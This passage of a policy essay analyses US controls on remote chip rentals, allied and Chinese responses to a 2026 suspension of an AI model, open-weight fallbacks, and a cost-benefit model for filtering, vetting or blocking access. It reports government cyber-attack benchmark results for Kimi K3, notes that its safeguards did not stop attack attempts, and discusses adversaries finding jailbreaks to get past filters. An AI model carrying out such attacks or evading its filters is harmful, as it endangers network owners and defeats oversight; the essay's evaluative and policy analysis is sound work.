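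BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop such rentals. As an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November 2026, before BIS had considered public comments. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from the listed countries. These are China, Russia, Iran, 19 other arms-embargoed countries, and Macau. As before, a company counts as being from one of them if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are there.

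The licence requirement continues to apply after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Malaysia first serves local banks and later rents the same chips to a Chinese AI laboratory, the operator needs a licence once the rental exceeds the threshold. Operators that already exceeded it on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case.

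The rule relies heavily on customer checks. A chip seller must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use unless the seller first resolves the doubt.

The checks may also have to cover a customer's own clients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also applies to a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot for Chinese businesses could therefore bring its data centre under the rule. So a control on chips can also restrict who can use a finished model.

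The data centre requirement has an exception for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content. A company from a listed country can rent as much computing power as it wants for such a system if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese online shop could use the chips to decide which shoes to show a customer, but not to write descriptions of the shoes, because the exception excludes systems that generate new content.

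A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS sees an unusually high risk that chips will be diverted from these five countries. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries already faced a licence requirement for such chips. BIS can add more, and it threatens penalties, such as import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

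### How much computing power the threshold allows

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them fall just under the threshold (11,984,824 TPP) and 758 just over it (12,000,656). Fewer chips are needed if they are newer, and National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300s are enough.

A customer can't avoid the threshold simply by renting in several places. Suppose a company from Shenzhen rents 400 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, well below the limit. But if the operator has networked the two sites to share work as a single pool, they count as "linked data centers", however far apart they are. The total is then about 12.7 million TPP, and the operator needs a licence.

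If the two sites really operate separately, neither exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power that serves companies from listed countries separate. A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000. If it then tried to link them, they could come under the rule, but each operator might not know about the other nine.

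WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" because the Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much in a small order. It is also low compared with what training a frontier model requires. The Diffusion Rule's limit for weights was 10²⁶ operations. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second, so the time needed to reach that limit is

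10²⁶ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷) = about 133 million seconds, or 4.2 years

This assumes the chips always run at top speed, but real training is considerably slower. A company with 758 H100s therefore couldn't train a model of that size in a useful amount of time, though it could train smaller models or run a large one for many users. A low threshold still makes sense if BIS expects customers to combine capacity from several operators, because it allows each operator to contribute only a little.

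### What makes a company Chinese?

Although a company's headquarters are easy to check, the company can easily move them. The ultimate parent test deals with the simplest workaround, in which a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore. It works less well when a company has no single parent. If three Chinese investors each own 30 per cent of a Singaporean company, they own 90 per cent together, but none has a majority.

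This may be why the November rule also requires data centre operators to check ownership and control. According to Holland & Knight, the instructions appear to make control relevant to identifying an ultimate parent, although the licence requirement itself mentions only headquarters. An operator that finds a customer has a large Chinese shareholder may therefore be unsure whether that customer is prohibited or just needs further checks.

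Anthropic adopted an explicit ownership test for its own customers in September 2025. It already refused to serve China and some other countries, but Chinese groups could still open accounts through subsidiaries abroad. It therefore barred organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic argued that such organisations could face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The Singaporean company with three Chinese investors would fail this test if the investors were companies, because together they own 90 per cent of it.

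Even a percentage threshold doesn't settle every case. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 70 per cent of a start-up. The Chinese company's economic share of the start-up is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent. But it controls the holding company, which controls the start-up, so the start-up would count as majority-owned under a test that follows control through each step. A customer with 49 per cent Chinese ownership passes either test, even if its Chinese shareholder appoints the management.

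The US government has its own 50 per cent test, but it isn't in force. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. The government suspended the rule that November under a trade truce with China, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a blacklisted company's subsidiary may avoid restrictions that apply to its parent, although the separate headquarters test for advanced chips still applies.

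### Why renting computing power was not an export

BIS's advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 covered rented computing power as well as remote use of software. BIS treated renting out computing power as a service outside the export rules because the provider didn't send the user any goods, software or technology, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

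The November rule keeps this position for cloud computing in general, but it attaches a condition to the chips about who may use them. A seller that ships servers to Malaysia for a Chinese tenant is exporting goods in the ordinary sense, so this part of the rule avoids much of the dispute over whether answering a prompt is an export.

The legal argument is weaker for chips that are already in place. BIS treats a switch to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even if nobody moves or sells the chips. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition existing operators would break if they carried on without a licence after the 90 days. The firm also doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, because BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that authority but has not become law.

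BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal, and it advises violators to report themselves. The 2023 test covers chips sent "for an entity" from a listed country, and BIS now says this has always included a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The wording can be read that way, but cloud companies had good reason to read it more narrowly while the bureau's earlier opinions stood. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

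Operators must therefore consider two tests. The table applies both to data centres that use only H100s and have one Chinese customer.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese customer | Share of capacity | TPP provided | Above 12,000,000 TPP? | More than half of capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 4.7 million | No | Yes |
| 1,500 | 700 | 47% | 11.1 million | No | No |
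| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 4,900 | 49% | 77.6 million | Yes | No |

Shortly before the government acted, Nvidia told data centre operators to get 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. As the last row shows, a large operator could comply and still provide Chinese companies with more than six times the new threshold.

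### What sorting by country catches and misses

The November rule targets remote access to computing power. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimates that remote access provides 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that, before the rule, the institute had forecast that overseas rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. If these estimates are roughly right, rentals supply much more computing power than smuggling does, but ending them completely would still leave China with about three quarters of what it has.

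Companies can also apply a headquarters test more easily than the June order's nationality test, because data centre operators have contracts with their customers and can ask for their ownership records. Sorting by country also spares most allies, unlike the June order.

Country rules are weak mainly because a company's country is a poor guide to what the company will do. The rule restricts a Chinese military contractor, but it also restricts a Chinese drug company that wants to design cancer treatments, unless BIS grants the drug company a licence. A criminal group with a respectable company in Norway passes the test. Case-by-case licensing can correct some of the unnecessary restrictions, but it brings back the slow individual decisions that country rules are supposed to avoid. Officials may never notice the companies that are wrongly allowed through.

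Intermediaries can also hide who the customer is. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its address alone would not have revealed the problem, so the new checks also cover a data centre's customers and their owners, though they still depend on records that the customers supply.

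The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States. According to National Law Review, chips installed there have not been exported, so the rule's text does not restrict a Chinese company that rents them. American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Malaysia, but the Chinese customer gets the same computing power from either.

The rules for each country change with diplomacy as well as risk. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences to export some advanced chips to China case by case. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, capped shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States and required recipients to screen remote users. Ten months later the government restricted rentals of similar chips abroad. China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings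 between the two countries' leaders and warned of countermeasures.

Enforcement will probably matter more than the exact threshold. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Mint that the rule would be a "pretty big shift" if it got "at least half-hearted enforcement". Malaysia is the first major test because it is the largest centre for these rentals. American officials are due to vet the owners of Nvidia chips there before the February deadline. If operators drop their Chinese customers, the chips may go to American companies instead, but Mint also warns that some owners may try to smuggle them into China.

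## What do countries do when access can be taken away?

A country that relies on foreign chips or models can lose them when another government changes its rules. Political scientists call this kind of exposure weaponised interdependence. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which someone can exploit a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

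Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, introduced the idea to explain American power over finance and the Internet. Large networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs. Banks around the world, for example, send payment instructions through one messaging service, SWIFT. A government with legal power over a hub can cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect").

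A government can use a hub against other countries only if it has laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub's owner. In finance, the United States and its allies had these, so they could both collect data and cut other countries off. On the Internet, the United States could collect data from its technology companies but had no institution for making them cut other countries off. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic used export law to fill that gap, on the disputed theory that access to a hosted model is an export.

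A government could also use a hosted model for surveillance, since users send the model their code and plans. Mondaq reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the order to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Collecting this data would help Anthropic comply with a similar order, but it would also give the government more data to request.

Farrell and Newman predict that the more a state exploits its position in a network, the more others will try to protect themselves or leave. They expect states to stay only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Allies matter most, because they are the most likely to control other hubs or to be able to build replacements. The theory does not fit markets such as oil, which has so many sellers that no government controls a single point of supply.

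### Galileo and BeiDou

Several governments paid to build their own satellite navigation systems even though the United States already offered GPS for free. The European Union built Galileo with the European Space Agency. European ministers approved its development in 2002, and it began offering services in December 2016. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000 and completed a global system in 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of Galileo, BeiDou and Russia's revival of its own system, GLONASS, at tens of billions of dollars. They argue that the possibility of losing GPS was enough to make governments spend this money.

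The timing partly supports the view that Europe built Galileo because it feared losing access to GPS. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal two years before the European ministers' decision on Galileo, so a wish for better accuracy can't fully explain the project, and the United States could still deny GPS in a crisis. But European governments also wanted work for their space industry and a system under civilian control, and the timing fits those motives equally well. Fear of denial explains China's BeiDou better than it explains Galileo, because China's armed forces could hardly rely on a signal controlled by a likely opponent.

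The case also differs from the prediction in two ways. The United States never cut Europe off from GPS, so repeated coercion can't have been why Europe built Galileo. And Europeans kept using GPS, with Galileo as a backup; an ordinary phone now uses both.

This kind of insurance is harder to get for frontier AI, because a model falls behind within months, while a navigation signal stays useful for decades if the satellites are replaced. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, a rate that would raise it about 80-fold in five years (2.4⁵).

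### What governments said and did after June 2026

European politicians reacted to the June shutdown within days. A European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The French president warned that governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* describes European leaders as united in calling for the continent's own frontier models.

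Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Servers in Vienna wouldn't have prevented the June shutdown by themselves, because the order bound the company and covered every foreign user. Anthropic would have had to move beyond the reach of American law or hand over its weights.

On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. In it, the Commission admitted that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who can use them (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

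The EU's main diplomatic step brought it closer to Washington. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members needn't copy American controls on chip exports. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His first request was for guaranteed access to advanced chips and models, but he came home without even an informal promise. The G7 countries had discussed a "trusted partner" scheme in June, but by mid-October American controls had only tightened.

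China took the opportunity to make a rival offer. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and promised to cooperate with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO* (2026).

### Has anyone changed supplier?

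Most of the evidence of changed behaviour concerns trends that began before June. The clearest European example is Mistral, a French developer of AI models. Deutscher (2026) reported its €3 billion funding round on 8 September in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*. Samsung led the round, and a fund partly financed by the EU took part. CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard* links the round's timing to the June order and says the money will go mainly to data centres.

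Yet Mistral's annualised revenue had already passed $400 million by February, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. Its chief executive attributed the growth partly to European worries about depending on American services, so the events of June may have strengthened demand that already existed. Mistral also remains tied to American companies, since it buys its chips from Nvidia and agreed in July to let Microsoft's cloud customers use its data centres.

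Usage figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among competing models, look more dramatic. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Chinese models handled about 60 per cent of the text US companies processed there in July. One estimate put the share below 10 per cent a year earlier. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* had warned that countries might turn to Chinese AI after the shutdown, and these figures seem to support that.

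They don't, for four reasons. First, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund) dates the rise from March, and Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on the site. Second, the 60 per cent figure covers American companies, which the order did not single out. Third, price explains much of the shift. If a Chinese model costs a fifth as much per unit of text, a 60 per cent share of the text is only 23 per cent of the spending (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 5)). Fourth, OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models easily, unlike a bank that has built one into its systems.

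Large European firms seem to have changed little in response to the shutdown. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, told Raconteur that most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes partnerships that Thales and Telefónica signed with Google Cloud in May, but those deals came before the shutdown, so they aren't evidence of how firms responded to it.

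Staying with a foreign model can be rational even when access could be cut off. Suppose an American model is worth €10 million a year to a bank, and the best alternative is worth €8 million. The bank sees a one in ten chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it €5 million. Its expected loss is €0.5 million a year, well below the €2 million it would give up by switching. If a tested fallback would reduce the cost of a cut-off to €1 million, the expected loss would fall to €0.1 million, so the bank should be willing to pay up to €0.4 million a year for the fallback. With numbers like these, a rational customer would complain about the risk but keep the American model and pay for a fallback, much as Europe kept using GPS while it built Galileo.

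### How capable is the open-weight fallback?

The cheapest safeguard against losing access is an open-weight model, which no government can switch off once a user has a copy. In July 2026 the strongest candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its cyber abilities before Moonshot released the weights. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

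One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. In the other test, The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

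| Result | Kimi K3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 vulnerabilities | 20 of 41 on average for the most capable models |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 for GLM-5.2, 28.5 for the leading US models |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the strongest closed models |

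UK AISI and CAISI turned off the closed American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison is with what those models can do rather than what the public gets. They didn't have to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The network was also easier to attack than a real one, because the testers gave each model a way in and built a path for it to find, and no defenders responded to alarms. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

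The two tests have different implications for attackers. If Kimi K3 really succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A low success rate may be enough against a badly defended network, although repeated attempts could set off alarms on a real network. Repetition would probably help much less with arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 never achieved.

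Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. But the next version could stay closed. China could restrict its companies' future models, perhaps after somebody used one against Chinese interests. Compliance Week argues that Beijing would need to add little to its existing rules to do so. A company could also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons, a risk that Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen raised in June.

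The US government could also make this fallback harder to use. In July, after reports that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a group writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies asked it to preserve access. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a similar appeal two days later. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a download site or a hosting company.

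### Running models at home

"Sovereign AI" can mean anything from training a frontier model to running someone else's model on local servers. Woodward and Rogoyski consider training a frontier model unrealistic for every country except the United States and China, which made all fifty top-ranked models in one index. They consider running a model locally feasible for most governments, at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would cover sensitive government work and critical infrastructure.

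Their figures suggest why. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, which would cost about $2 million to $3 million. One such installation could not serve a whole country, but it could keep a national cyber agency working through a shutdown. But the weights are useless without chips, and a government that waits for a crisis to buy the chips may need an American licence.

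Training a model to match an older one's performance also gets cheaper over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better methods halve the computing power required about every eight months. A training run that needs $80 million of computing today would need about $10 million in two years (three halvings), even if chips didn't improve. A state can therefore own a respectable model if it accepts being behind the frontier.

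Countries can share the cost, and Europe has the largest such plan. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. That total of 400,000 to 500,000 is less than the roughly 550,000 chips that Woodward and Rogoyski report for a single American site, Colossus 2. Europe would still import the chips, and its industry pays about twice as much for electricity as industry in the United States.

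European researchers disagree about whether Europe should try harder to build its own frontier models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European countries built together. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that Europe won't be able to develop models like Mythos in competition with the United States. He would focus instead on securing access through contracts, backed by data centre investment and credible trade threats.

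### Would a guarantee hold?

A contract with an AI company offers little protection, because a government order overrides it. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June generally had no contractual remedy. A guarantee would have to come from the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking it for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

Reiners thinks Washington should agree, though he calls the European fears overblown. He argues that the June order was a hasty reaction to a reported jailbreak and that the United States has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies. He may be right about the motive, but a hospital that loses its security software is in the same position whether or not anyone meant to coerce it. A guarantee against accidents would be worth having and should be easier for Washington to give.

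Promises of this kind are easy to break, as the short life of the AI Diffusion Rule suggests. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America’s AI warning shot*, therefore wants middle powers to bargain together, using what each controls. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines are used to make advanced chips; South Korea makes memory chips; and Japan makes other chipmaking equipment. This reverses the roles in Farrell and Newman's theory, since the dependent states would use chokepoints of their own. It also requires more of its members than the other alternatives do, because each must be willing to lose sales to protect the others' access.

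Dada also wants Europe to raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 5 to 20 per cent in five years and to offer sites for American data centres in exchange for access agreements. If the world total doubled every year, Europe's computing power would have to grow 128-fold (4 × 2⁵) to reach that share.

### How much time does withholding buy?

A producer state that withholds a closed model can delay others' access to its capabilities only until an open-weight model matches it. If that takes six months, the delay lasts at most six months, and it is shorter if another company sells something similar.

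The Kimi K3 assessment gives the gap in test results, not in months, but other evidence allows a rough estimate of the time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, or 53 per cent, in July. If the two exercises were similar, Kimi K3 was about half a year behind those models. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, Schneier (2026) assumed in June that open models were less than a year behind. The gap in writing exploits may well be longer, because Kimi K3 failed completely at the hardest stage.

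Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. A producer state can accept this and still justify a six-month delay as a head start for defenders. Schneier, who is sceptical of bans, also grants that a delay might be useful if people used it well.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. They argue that attackers can use open-weight models or abuse ordinary accounts, so a country cut off from frontier AI may face nearly the best attacks without the best defences. As evidence that AI helps defenders, they cite a Google system that in July 2025 found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

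They also concede that the danger they describe is mostly in the future. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as old software and stolen passwords, and much defensive work doesn't need a frontier model. They write that a poor country would almost certainly gain more security today by spending money on fixing those failings than on training a model.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because some software is shared and some isn't. When an American company uses a restricted model to fix a flaw in a common operating system, a hospital in Oslo gets the fix with its next update, so it benefits from the head start without having access to the model. But nobody in America will check the records system that a Norwegian contractor wrote for that hospital. Withholding the model from Norwegian defenders leaves the flaws in such software in place until attackers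 have a tool that can find them.

The case for delaying access is therefore strong for adversaries but much weaker for allied defenders, unless they are likely to leak access. The June order didn't make this distinction. It also led to a shutdown that kept Mythos 5 from American defenders for the order's first two weeks, so they lost part of the head start a delay is supposed to give them.

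## How can a government choose among the three levers?

A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability from adversaries, but not from allied hospitals, has to decide which lever to use and on whom. Six questions matter most:

- How much harm could misuse do?
- Can anyone separate harmful uses from useful ones?
- Can anyone identify the users?
- Could users get the same capability elsewhere?
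- How quickly must the government act?
- Can it reverse the decision later, and can someone independent review it?

The answers can conflict. In June 2026 American officials feared serious harm and acted as if they had little time, which favours blocking. But according to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same software flaws, which favours leaving access open.

### From the questions to a lever

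A government can often deal with misuse after it happens, so serious harm alone doesn't justify limiting access. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain" in which someone acquires a capability, misuses it and causes harm, and others then respond. Societies mostly act late in this chain, when more facts are available, by limiting damage or punishing offenders. Anderljung and Hazell support restricting a capability when later measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can target misuse. They give nuclear weapons as an example because defending against them is difficult.

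Filtering works only if someone can tell harmful requests from useful ones. In 2021 two researchers reversed one setting in a drug-discovery program, and within hours it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules. Anderljung and Hazell suggest hosting such programs and withholding any molecule above a set toxicity, with an approval process for researchers who need those results to develop countermeasures. This is possible because the program already estimates toxicity. There is no comparable measure for telling a defender's question about a software flaw from an attacker's.

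Governments that can't separate the content they want to block from the rest of a site tend to block too much. Turkey blocked all of YouTube over particular content because it lacked the technology to filter single pages on foreign sites, according to Human Rights Guide's *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey*.

An access restriction requires someone who can check users and turn them away. A company that hosts a model can close access at its servers, as Anthropic did within hours, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. Once weights are published, there is no point at which anyone can control access. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can track by serial number, but that claim is too strong for hosted models.

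When a government must act quickly, it has reason to choose whichever lever is ready. Lawfare notes that an is-informed letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new rule would normally need. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for using one, which is that if a bypass might expose cyber capabilities to foreigners, the cautious course is to stop access first and judge the technical evidence later. This argument justifies a suspension only for as long as the assessment takes. If officials can establish in two days whether a bypass is serious, they need another reason to keep a control in place for 18 days, as they did in June.

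Suspending first also assumes that the government can undo the suspension. It can do so with a hosted model, although customers may have lost work in the meantime. Nobody can recall published weights, so officials who are unsure about a risk have more reason to delay a release of weights than to delay a hosted service.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the best lever changes as the harm grows. Suppose open access to a system gives society a benefit of 100 and causes harm *H*, measured in the same units. A filter keeps 95 per cent of the benefit and lets through 10 per cent of the harm. Vetting keeps only 20 per cent of the benefit, because it excludes most people, and lets through 1 per cent of the harm. If the two fail independently, the filter also lets through 10 per cent of the harm that vetted users attempt, so using both lets through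 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1 per cent, of *H*.

| Option | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 100 | *H* | 100 − *H* |
| Filter | 95 | 0.1*H* | 95 − 0.1*H* |
| Vetting | 20 | 0.01*H* | 20 − 0.01*H* |
| Vetting plus filter | 19 | 0.001*H* | 19 − 0.001*H* |
| Blockage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best option is the one with the highest net value. Setting the net values of two options equal gives the harm at which one overtakes the other:

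- The filter overtakes open access when 100 − *H* = 95 − 0.1*H*, so *H* = 5 ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6.
- Vetting plus a filter overtakes the filter when 95 − 0.1*H* = 19 − 0.001*H*, so *H* = 76 ÷ 0.099, or about 768.
- Blockage overtakes vetting plus a filter when 19 − 0.001*H* = 0, so *H* = 19,000.

Vetting alone is never the best choice, because it beats vetting plus a filter only when *H* is below about 111, and at that level a filter alone is much better than either. Blocking is best only if the harm from open access would be at least 190 times the benefit.

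Anderljung and Hazell propose a related calculation, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply the ratio of harm to benefit (*H* ÷ 100 here) by a "Targetedness Ratio", which in their formula is a measure's reduction in misuse divided by its reduction in legitimate use. The filter removes 90 per cent of the harm and 5 per cent of the benefit, a ratio of 18, so it is worth having when *H* exceeds 5.6, as before. Vetting removes 99 per cent of the harm and 80 per cent of the benefit, a ratio of about 1.24, so it is better than open access when *H* exceeds 81.

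A government that compared vetting only with open access would therefore adopt vetting when *H* is 100. Vetting would have a net value of 19, but the filter's would be 85. Officials need to compare a strict measure with milder ones as well as with doing nothing.

The case for control is weaker when attackers could use another system. If a share *s* of the harm would occur anyway, no lever prevents that part, and (1 − *s*)*H* replaces *H*. When *s* is 0.5, every threshold doubles. But legitimate users may have substitutes too. If a share *b* of the benefit is available elsewhere, the thresholds are multiplied by (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *s*) instead. When other models serve attackers and legitimate users equally well (*b* = *s*), the thresholds don't change, but the choice of lever matters less.

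### When vetting and filtering fail together

When blockage is best depends heavily on the assumption that the two levers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the extra nine add no protection.

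Vetting and filtering could easily fail together. An intelligence service that can set up a convincing front company probably also has the resources to search for a jailbreak. Suppose the filter misses a share *q* of the harm that vetted users attempt. Using both levers lets through 0.01*qH*, and blockage becomes better than using both when *H* exceeds 1,900 ÷ *q*. If *q* is 1, the filter does nothing against vetted users, so vetting alone is better than using both, and blockage becomes better than vetting alone when *H* exceeds 2,000.

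| Assumption | Open access | Filter | Vetting | Blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures (*q* = 0.1) | Below 5.6 | 5.6 to 768 | 768 to 19,000, with a filter | Above 19,000 |
| Independent failures, half the harm occurs anyway | Below 11.1 | 11.1 to 1,535 | 1,535 to 38,000, with a filter | Above 38,000 |
| Filter misses half the harm from vetted users (*q* = 0.5) | Below 5.6 | 5.6 to 800 | 800 to 3,800, with a filter | Above 3,800 |
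| Filter misses all the harm from vetted users (*q* = 1) | Below 5.6 | 5.6 to 833 | 833 to 2,000, without a filter | Above 2,000 |

Correlation barely changes the point at which vetting becomes worthwhile, but it lowers the threshold for blocking from 19,000 to 2,000. A government that relies on both vetting and filtering for a very dangerous system therefore needs to know how well the filter works against people who could pass the vetting, which an average error rate doesn't show.

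Another assumption in the model is that the filter reduces vetted users' benefit by only 5 per cent. The loss could be far greater for security engineers, because so many of their legitimate requests look like attacks. If the filter halved the benefit to vetted users, vetting without a filter would be best when *H* is between 833 and 1,111. This is another reason to give trusted partners weaker filters.

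Nobody knows *H* for a new frontier model. But a filter is the best lever across a range of *H* whose upper end is more than 100 times its lower end. Two officials whose estimates of the harm differ tenfold may therefore still agree on which lever to use.

### The human-rights test

The model adds up benefits and harms across everyone, so it could justify a heavy loss for a few people who did nothing wrong. Human-rights law protects individuals against this. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A government may limit that freedom only if the measure has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim such as national security, and is necessary in a democratic society.

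Necessity includes proportionality. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal to keep AI output from overloading human reviewers, applies the usual test, under which a measure must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, and be the least burdensome way to do so. The burden must also not be excessive compared with the benefit. Under the proposal, people would wait longer if their submissions took more work to review. A legitimate applicant whose submission is eight times the normal limit would wait sixteen hours, so a rule that is proportionate in general can still be excessive for one person. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore recommends a maximum wait and exceptions for hardship.

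Two rulings show how judges apply the test to Internet blocks. The first is the European Court of Human Rights' *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). In June 2009, a Turkish court ordered a block on one website because its owner was accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic. The site was hosted on Google Sites, a service for building websites. The telecommunications authority said it could block the site only by blocking the whole service, and the Turkish court agreed the next day. Ahmet Yıldırım then lost access to his own unrelated Google Sites page, where he published his academic work.

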